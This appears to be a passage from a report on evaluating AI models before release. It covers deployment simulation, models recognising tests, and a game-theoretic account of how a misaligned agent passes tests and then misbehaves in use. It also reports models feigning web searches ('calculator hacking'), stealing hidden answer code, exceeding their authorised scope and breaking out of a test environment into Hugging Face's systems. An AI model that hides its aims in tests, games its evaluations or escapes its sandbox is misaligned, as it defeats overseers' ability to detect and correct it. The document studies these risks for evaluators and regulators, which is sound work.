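| "Calculator hacking" | 11 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

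In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. A developer who relied on the forecast would have expected this to become much rarer than under GPT-5.2, but it became three times as common, which was 21 times the forecast rate.

OpenAI was testing its own method, with its own graders and private conversations, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison on the same data. To its credit, the team reported that its main hypothesis had failed, and it corrected a copying error that had made the simulation look better. After the corrections, the simulation still forecast rates better than the older tests, with a p-value of 0.047. Williams and colleagues say this doesn't count as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

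Outsiders can run a weaker version of the test with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent conversations.

### Where the errors came from

To find the source of the errors, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 through the simulation again, this time on its own conversations instead of GPT-5.2's. This splits each error into two factors:

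forecast / real rate = (simulated rate on GPT-5.2's conversations / simulated rate on its own) × (simulated rate on its own / real rate).

Tests before release can mispredict how an AI system will behave in use because people may ask a new model for different things than they asked earlier models. Even with the right conversations, some error remains because the simulation's software and tools don't work exactly like the real ones. This second source of error corresponds to model discrepancy, and a larger sample doesn't reduce it.

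The discrepancy caused most of the largest errors. Without it, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. This is encouraging, because engineers can repair software more easily than they can predict what people will ask. Williams and colleagues think the main fault was that the simulation generated replies with a different system from the one the public uses. They have since fixed this, but only new forecasts will show how much the fix helps.

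A developer could also use the old model to estimate the discrepancy between simulated and real rates, in the spirit of Kennedy and O'Hagan. GPT-5.2 produced harassing content at a rate of 37.6 per 100,000 replies in the simulation and 56 in real use, so the simulated rate was about two thirds of the real one. GPT-5.4's simulated rate was 36.5. Scaling it up in the same proportion gives 54, which is closer to the real rate of 63.4. Across the nine kinds of disallowed content, this correction would have reduced the typical error from a factor of about 1.5 to about 1.4. This modest gain was calculated after the fact, and the correction assumes that the simulation distorts both models' behaviour equally.

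Differences between testing and real use are a bigger problem for AI systems that act, for example by editing files and sending requests. Rebuilding everything such a system might touch for a test is often impractical, and running an untested model on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. OpenAI therefore had another AI model imitate the tools, and tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by its own staff. A judging model saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. When the imitator had the original code, records of earlier tool responses and other aids, the judge was wrong 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without those aids, the judge was wrong only 11.6% of the time. However, the researchers had tuned the imitator against this judge, so a more capable model might still detect the difference.

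### Failures too rare to sample

Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. The chance that it appears at least once in a simulation of one million is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%.

If people have 10 million conversations a day with the released model (an invented figure), the failure will happen about once a day, even though the simulation had a 90% chance of missing it. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 30 million simulated conversations without a failure to be reasonably sure that the rate is no higher than one in 10 million.

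Sampling more heavily where failures are likely can help. Suppose one in 1,000 conversations is about a particular subject, and the failure occurs in one in 10,000 of those and nowhere else. A developer who collects 100,000 conversations about that subject should see about ten failures, and can divide the resulting rate by 1,000 to get the overall rate. But this requires knowing which subject is dangerous. It also doesn't work if the danger comes from something the old model couldn't do, because the old conversations won't contain requests for it. The ice-sheet models without ice streams had the same weakness.

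The search for new kinds of misbehaviour found none in about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4. The researchers had calculated that finding none would rule out, with 95% confidence, any new kind that occurs in more than about one reply in 35,000. The calculation assumes that the search never misses a kind that appears at least ten times. The only evidence for this is one retrospective test, in which the search found calculator hacking in a simulation of GPT-5.1.

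### When the tested system can recognise the test

An AI model might behave differently when it is being tested, unlike the seal on the space station's door, which leaks at the same rate whether or not engineers are measuring it. Volkswagen's diesel cars did so because their software was programmed to detect emissions tests and switch to a cleaner mode, but an AI model might do so without anyone having programmed it to. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers tried to prevent self-copying computer programs from copying quickly by checking their rate during test periods. The programs evolved to copy themselves slowly during those periods and quickly the rest of the time, without having to intend it, because selection favoured whatever passed the test.

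Ordinary AI evaluations are easy to recognise. In the OpenAI study, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read finished transcripts and judged whether each was a test. It labelled 98.9–100% of the transcripts from every group of ordinary evaluations as tests, often from obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It labelled only 5.4% of real conversations as tests, and the rate for simulated deployments was within a factor of 2.6 of that.

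That is a strong argument for using real requests, but the comparison was easier than a true forecast. GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations, whereas an unreleased model has to continue conversations that another model began. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had AI models rewrite up to nine of the last messages in a conversation and then judge whether it was a test. Which model had written the original still explained 8–11% of the variation in those judgments. Such traces of another model might help a model recognise a simulated deployment, although the study doesn't show that they would. OpenAI's comparison couldn't have detected this effect.

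### What passing a test is worth

Game theory can show how much it matters whether an AI system recognises that it is being tested. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) and later work by Kovařík and colleagues analyse an agent whose aims may conflict with the developer's. The agent takes n tests, and the developer releases it only if it behaves well in all of them. In use, the agent gains g from behaving well and b from behaving badly, where b is positive and larger than g. An agent that isn't released gains nothing. The agent needn't have real desires, as long as it acts as if it were maximising this gain.

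Suppose the agent has no memory of earlier tests and can't distinguish a test from real use. It can then choose only a single probability p of behaving well, which applies every time. Its expected gain is

pⁿ × [p × g + (1 − p) × b].

The first part is the chance of passing all the tests, and the second is the average gain in use. A higher p makes release more likely but reduces the gain afterwards. Setting the derivative to zero gives n × b = (n + 1) × (b − g) × p, so the best choice for the agent is

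p = nb / ((n + 1)(b − g)),

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. The table shows the results when bad behaviour is worth 10.

| Gain from good behaviour (g) | Behaves well, 1 test | Passes, 1 test | Behaves well, 9 tests | Passes, 9 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 90% | 39% |
| −10 | 25% | 25% | 45% | 0.08% |

An agent that gains a little from good behaviour will behave perfectly if it faces nine tests. The tests don't reveal its aims, but they make it safe for as long as it can't tell when it is being tested. Chen and colleagues call this effect disciplining. An agent that would rather not be released than behave well almost always fails the tests, which they call screening.

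Disciplining can be weaker if the developer sometimes skips the tests. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with gains of 10 and 1, in which the developer decides before each of up to two tests whether to run it, and runs it with a probability of 80%. The agent's best choice is then to behave well about 55% of the time, compared with 74% if both tests are certain. Screening doesn't get weaker in this example, because the agent fails more of the tests it faces. The developer releases it about 48% of the time, compared with 55% if both tests are certain.

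Even under ideal conditions, passing tests is weaker evidence than it looks. Kovařík and colleagues consider a coding assistant that has a 50% chance of being misaligned and faces 1,000 tests. If a misaligned assistant simply wrote insecure code 1% of the time, passing every test would reduce the chance that the assistant is misaligned to less than one in 20,000. If a misaligned assistant instead chooses its behaviour strategically, with g = 0, it passes every test 37% of the time. By Bayes' rule, passing then lowers the chance of misalignment only from 50% to 27%. If the assistant is misaligned and the developer uses it 10,000 times, it will write insecure code about ten times.

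If a misaligned agent can always recognise a test, it will behave well in every test and badly in use. It then passes as reliably as an aligned agent, so the chance of misalignment stays at 50% however many tests there are.

Recognizing only some real tasks can be almost as harmful as recognizing all of them. Suppose g is 0 and a tenth of real tasks contain something that no test could, such as a bank payment that really goes through. With nine tests, the agent's best plan is to behave well until it sees such a clue. It passes every test and then misbehaves in a tenth of its real tasks, and adding tests won't expose it. With 999 tests, this is still the best plan even if only one real task in 1,000 contains a clue.

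The developer is better off in the opposite case, where most tests are recognizable as tests but real tasks contain no clues. An agent that sees no clue will then conclude that it is probably in real use, and it may misbehave. A few very realistic tests can therefore catch it. Chen and colleagues also proved that enough tests can screen out misaligned agents when the clues are noisy, provided the developer commits to a release rule in advance.

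All of this assumes the evaluator notices every instance of bad behaviour. If the agent can do harm that looks like an honest mistake, it will do that instead, and more tests of the same kind won't reveal it.

### Do current models behave differently in tests?

The game describes what an agent with conflicting aims would do, but it doesn't establish whether today's models have such aims. There is much stronger evidence that models can recognise tests than that they change their behaviour as a result.

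Li and colleagues, from the research group LASR Labs and the UK's AI Security Institute, asked 12 models to classify 746 transcripts as tests or real use. They measured the chance that a model would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation. Guessing would give 50%. For the 12 models, this chance ranged from 76% to 89%, and the newest model from each of three companies did better than that company's older ones. These results are well below the almost perfect recognition in OpenAI's study, probably because the transcripts and questions were different.

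Models rarely mention that they have recognised a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six models whose internal calculations anyone can inspect. In each model, they found a pattern of internal activity that distinguished test questions from ordinary conversations, scoring above 70% on the same measure. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's replies to test questions gave no sign that it had recognised a test, and the internal pattern did not reliably predict which replies would give one. The pattern may partly reflect the style of the questions, but the result still suggests that a model's written replies alone are not enough to judge whether it has recognised a test.

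An experiment by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, comes closer to showing an effect on behaviour. According to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), Anthropic altered the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suppress its stated awareness of being tested. In some cases, this made the model more likely to take harmful actions in scenarios designed to tempt it. Part of its good behaviour may therefore have depended on recognising the test. Alternatively, the alteration may have disrupted the model more generally, since Heidari and colleagues found that strong alterations of this kind can degrade a model's replies.

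### Which checks carry over from physical models?

Most of the checks used on physical models also work for forecasts of common misbehaviour in ordinary conversations. Developers can register blind forecasts, score them against a simple rival and use the old model to estimate the discrepancy. Unlike climate scientists, they can also compare 20 forecasts with outcomes within weeks of every release. That record is a better basis for an error band than the number of simulated conversations. OpenAI's forecasts were generally within a factor of 2 to 5 of the real rates, so a forecast of 10 per 100,000 could come with a range of 2 to 50, plus a warning that one forecast was wrong by a factor of 21.

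As with the blood pump, the evidence applies only to a stated use. OpenAI left out business customers, conversations with attached files and software developers who build on its models, so the record provides little evidence about these uses. Extrapolating to them is harder than for the pump, because no known law describes how a language model's behaviour changes when it gains a new tool.

A clean test record can be weaker evidence for an AI model than for a mechanical part. Engineers can count a seal's successes in realistic tests as evidence because the seal can't respond to being tested. For an AI model, evaluators first have to check whether it can distinguish their tests from real use. If it can, good behaviour in those tests is weak evidence against deliberate misbehaviour, however many tests it passes. The tests can still reveal unintended mistakes, and a failure is still informative.

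## How should developers and regulators decide when AI evaluations are unfinished?

A developer rarely has complete test results when it decides whether to release an AI model. Whether it should wait for more depends partly on how much of the release it could take back.

### Which releases can a developer undo?

Most companies offer their most capable models as a hosted service, in which the model runs on the company's computers and people send it requests. If the model turns out to be dangerous, the company can limit what it answers, cut off some users or withdraw it, but can't undo what people have already done with it.

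Some developers also publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone who copies them can run the model elsewhere and more easily remove its safeguards. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the second International AI Safety Report that such models "cannot be recalled once released". In July 2025, OpenAI postponed its open-weight model for the second time (PhoneArena, *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo*). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted more safety tests because "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (The Hans India, *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety*). OpenAI published the weights that August.

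In an invented example, a new model has a 10% chance of a hidden flaw. If the flaw exists and the company only hosts the model, it will notice the flaw within a month and withdraw the model after 5 units of damage. If it publishes the weights, the flaw will cause 100 units of damage. Another month of testing would find the flaw half the time but lose 2 units of benefit from delayed use. Testing would prevent an expected 0.25 units of damage from a hosted model, which is less than the benefit lost, and 5 units from published weights, which is more. The company should therefore host the model now and keep the weights back.

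A month of hosted use could also serve as the test, since it would do only 0.5 units of damage on average. But it would reveal only flaws that appear while the company's safeguards are running. If the model becomes dangerous once someone removes the safeguards, the company has to test a version without them before it publishes anything.

Even the decision to build a model is partly irreversible. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) assumes that a regulator can't reverse research at all, because people who have learned to build a bomb will always know how. A company can delete a dangerous model, but its staff will still know how they trained it.

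### What ten runs can establish

The UK's AI Security Institute tests how well AI models can attack computer networks. Its report *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers a model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Claude Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. In May, the institute reported that a newer version had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts (quoted in Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

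The success rate doubled, but ten runs of each version are too few to establish that the newer one is better at this attack. By Fisher's exact test, chance alone would divide the nine successes at least this unevenly 37% of the time. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, the institute would need about 42 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level.

The newer version also completed a second simulated network, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. This makes an improvement more plausible. But even if the earlier version had failed all of 10 attempts on that network, chance would produce a difference that large 21% of the time.

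For some decisions, the difference between the versions doesn't matter. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true rate as low as 7%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who could try ten times would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. The April result was therefore enough to justify restricting the model, as long as real networks are like the simulated one.

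An AI evaluation may be finished and still leave a question open. The simulated network had no active defenders or security monitoring, so the tests didn't show whether the model could take over a well-defended company, and another hundred runs on the same network wouldn't show that either.

### One model with three time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is the number of hours a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR scored such attempts.

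| Scoring of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. Excluding attempts that involved cheating instead removed all the data for several of the long tasks, much as the space station's crew lost its most difficult runs.

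Repeating the tests wouldn't show which number is right, because the two measure different things. The 270-hour figure counts cheating as success, but stealing an answer doesn't show that the model could have done the work, so it is a poor estimate of how well the model writes software. If the model could also have done the task honestly, the 11-hour figure, which counts cheating as failure, is too low. For someone worried about break-ins, the cheating is evidence of a relevant skill, though a time horizon isn't a good measure of that skill either.

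METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded from the long-term trend, and from other test scores that OpenAI had shared, that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research and was not far ahead of other leading models. That is a reasonable judgement about a model that resembles its predecessors, but a trend can't show a sudden jump in ability, which is one reason to take new measurements.

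The evidence was also not fully independent, because OpenAI had to approve METR's post and could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information. METR says it changed none of its conclusions after OpenAI's review, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

METR was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. If a later model appeared to misbehave much less, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. A regulator therefore can't conclude that a model is safer just because it has fewer recorded incidents.

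### Safeguards when nobody can rule out a danger

The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, because AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Governments that act too early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report makes no policy recommendations, so it doesn't say how much evidence is enough to act on.

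Pindyck's two irreversibilities favor opposite choices here too, and a partial step can sometimes avoid the worst of both. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter security and with filters aimed at requests for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It hadn't established that the model was dangerous enough to need them, but it could no longer rule that out. In July 2025, OpenAI likewise treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks online, as highly capable in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers took such precautions that year.

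A rough calculation supports this precautionary classification if the safeguards are cheap and effective. In an invented example, there is a 5% chance that the model could help someone do 100 units of damage, and safeguards that cost 1 unit would prevent 80% of it. The safeguards would prevent an expected 4 units of damage and would break even if the chance were only 1.25%, so the company can act without knowing whether the chance is 2% or 20%. Similarly, a generator on a hill would have been useful to TEPCO whatever the exact height of the wave.

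This argument supports adding safeguards, but it doesn't justify releasing the model. With those figures, the release still does 1 unit of expected damage with the safeguards in place. If users often get around the safeguards and only 20% of the damage is prevented, the expected damage is 4 units. Bengio and colleagues note that people can still sometimes obtain harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. The company therefore has to estimate how well its safeguards work and compare the remaining damage with the benefits of release. According to Bengio and colleagues, nobody outside the developer has an established way to check, before release, its decision to accept a risk.

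Both 2025 releases were staged commitments. The companies hosted the models, so they could tighten the safeguards if they found misuse or relax them if later tests were reassuring. Publishing the weights would have been a full commitment, because other people could then have removed the safeguards.

### GPT-6 Astra and its successor

OpenAI used both waiting and staging for GPT-6 Astra in 2026. In August, it paused parts of its work on the model. This may have been the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model over its hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August, after adding new safety and security requirements, but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold. Even if the pause taught OpenAI little about the model, it gave staff time to improve the safeguards. OpenAI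 also introduced an alignment evaluation that must be completed before internal use, since a model can do harm before any customer has access to it.

On 3 September, OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations and promised access for paying customers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It was the first model OpenAI had rated "critical" for cybersecurity, which means it might find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI restricted the most powerful of these capabilities to a small group of trusted testers.

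The few days between limited and general access are too short to test much. If a company typically takes a month to notice a break-in, OpenAI would learn almost nothing about break-ins before general access. For ordinary uses, the decision was therefore closer to a commitment, although OpenAI could still withdraw the model.

Restricting the strongest hacking capabilities to trusted testers is a better example of staging. It meets most of the conditions that made temporary sea defences worthwhile: the testers can use the model to find and repair weaknesses, and OpenAI can monitor a small group closely and end their access. The restriction protects other people only if the safeguards on the public version hold, and it will be harder to maintain if more customers ask for the full version.

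OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026).

Waiting seems right here, even though OpenAI could have withdrawn a hosted model after releasing it. A model that exceeds its permissions can damage the systems of people who never agreed to take part in a trial, so even a small initial release could do irreversible harm. OpenAI could also keep testing the model without releasing it. Customers already had GPT-6 Astra, so the delay only meant going without the improvement. NASA could similarly leave Starliner's crew on the space station because another capsule was available. The case for waiting would be weaker if the model had exceeded its permissions only rarely and harmlessly.

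### Why two economic models give opposite advice

These decisions concern single models. Economists have also asked how quickly a whole society should adopt AI while people are still learning about its harms, and their answers depend on how that learning happens.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster, and sectors using it at the time may be unable to switch back. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming.

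In one example, the chance of a disaster starts at 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance falls to about 8% by Bayes' rule. If a disaster happens, half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop using it and would lose between one and five times their output. The best plan in this example is to adopt the technology first in the sectors where it could do the least damage, and to take about 40 years to adopt it everywhere.

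Faster progress can be a reason to adopt a new technology more slowly. A more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and people who expect rapid growth lose relatively little from a short delay. By Acemoglu and Lensman's formula, if the technology's quality grows by 3.8% a year instead of 2.6%, it should enter its first sector after about 9 years instead of 18. But it should reach the last sector much later, with full adoption taking almost 60 years.

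Those dates depend heavily on the assumed speed of learning. If a disaster would arrive after 2 years on average instead of 20, the same formula gives full adoption after about 12 years at the lower growth rate. Acemoglu and Lensman stress that nobody knows the right values.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, distinguishes "lab learning" from learning by doing. In lab learning, people learn at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology, so waiting provides information without exposing anyone to harm. In learning by doing, harm comes to light only through use. In Gans's two-period model, the chance of discovering a real harm equals the share of society that adopts AI in the first period.

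This example uses Gans's set-up with invented numbers. Suppose full adoption brings 1 unit of benefit in each period and does 4 units of damage if AI is harmful. Suppose also that laboratory tests would detect a real harm half the time, and that both periods count equally. The table shows how much of society should adopt AI in the first period, depending on the initial chance that it is harmful.

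| How people learn | Can they undo adoption? | 20% chance of harm | 28% chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| They don't | Either | All | None |
| By using AI | Yes | All | All |
| By using AI | No | 67% | 43% |
| In the laboratory | Yes | All | None |
| In the laboratory | No | None | None |

At a 28% chance of harm, full adoption loses 0.12 units on average in the first period. But if people learn by using AI and can undo its adoption, they will discover any harm and stop. There is a 72% chance that AI is harmless, in which case it brings 1 unit in the second period. The total expected gain is 0.60 units, so everyone should adopt AI at once despite the expected loss in the first period.

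If people can't undo adoption, 43% of society should adopt the technology first. That gives a reasonable chance of discovering harm while leaving more than half of society free to avoid it. Compared with a society that can't learn at all, one that learns through use should be more cautious when the chance of harm is 20% and less cautious when it is 28%. If laboratory tests can reveal the harm instead, nobody should take an irreversible step before the results arrive.

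Gans's model makes learning by doing look better than it often is, because in the model full adoption reveals any harm within one period. If AI weakened pupils' ability to write, schools might not notice for years, and by then the AI could be hard to remove.

### The cases for delay and for speed

The choice between these approaches should depend on the type of harm. Researchers can test whether an AI model can break into a network before releasing it, so it makes sense to wait for the results. But tests can't show how a model will affect jobs. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* summarises Gans's view that slowing AI makes little sense for harms that only real use can reveal, unless the rollout is irreversible. Some common misbehaviour falls between these cases, because deployment simulation can reveal it without exposing anyone to it.

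The same AI model can pose both kinds of harm, which is a reason to release most of it but hold back the capabilities that have done badly in tests. For a regulator, this resembles the "regulatory sandbox" that Acemoglu and Lensman propose, in which firms may use the technology freely where it could do little damage but must wait elsewhere. Regulation is useful in their economic model because firms bear only part of the damage and so adopt the technology too quickly.

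Gans fears the opposite mistake of regulating too early. He points out that the benefits of AI are better documented than many of its suspected harms, and that even the prospect of regulation can discourage innovation. In one study he cites, patents on medical implants fell by 35% after their makers faced a possible extension of their legal liability. He would rather prepare to limit harm when it appears, for example by investing in cybersecurity and in tools against misinformation. This is a good plan for harms that develop slowly, but not for harms that are complete before anyone can react.

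*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes two views in favor of slowing AI development across the whole frontier. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that slower progress could provide a year or two for safety research and testing. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests limiting each leading company to a 1% chance per month of causing an existential catastrophe, as judged by outside assessors. The group also estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leaders stopped.

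Gan asks whether a regulator could keep the risk below such a ceiling without delaying progress by more than that year. In the scenario he studies, the most advanced model would carry about 57 times the permitted risk without new safety research. The research would have to halve the risk 5.8 times. Each halving takes 2.9 months if the company devotes all its computing to the work, so the total is about 17 months. The company has 30 months, with 18 for development at full speed and 12 of permitted delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no plan can meet both limits.

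When safety research is just productive enough for Gan's own plan to work, the plan lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. These figures rest on the AI Futures Project's judgements, so they illustrate the trade-off but don't measure it. Even a ceiling of 1% a month on the risk of catastrophe would allow a 26% chance of one over 30 months.

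The case for a slowdown depends on what developers do with the time. In Gan's model, a pause stops the danger from building stronger AI systems, but existing systems remain dangerous while people use them. A pause without safety research could leave everyone facing the same risk later.

### Where the comparison with a sea wall fails

Unlike the town's flood hazard, AI systems change while decision-makers wait for results. The AI Security Institute's April result for Claude Mythos Preview was out of date by mid-May. In November 2025, the institute estimated that AI's hacking capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Newer models then went well beyond that trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, though it was unclear whether this was a new trend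 or a single jump.

As with flood defences, a trigger set for the expected rate of change can come too late if change is faster than expected. If a safeguard takes three months to build, work has to start when capabilities reach 77% of the dangerous level if they double every eight months, but at 64% if they double every 4.7 months. A test result should also apply only to the version tested, so a developer that changes a model needs to repeat at least the tests on which the release depended.

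Testing itself can also do damage. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Finally, a developer that waits can't be sure its rivals will. Suppose another month of testing before publishing weights would prevent 5 units of expected damage but forgo 3 units of benefit from the model's use. If a rival might publish an equally dangerous model that month, waiting prevents less expected damage, and once the chance of that exceeds 40%, the damage prevented is smaller than the benefit lost. Each of two developers could reason this way and publish, even though both would have waited if they had trusted the other to wait. A regulator can change that calculation by making both wait, but only if its rules reach every developer close to publishing such a model.
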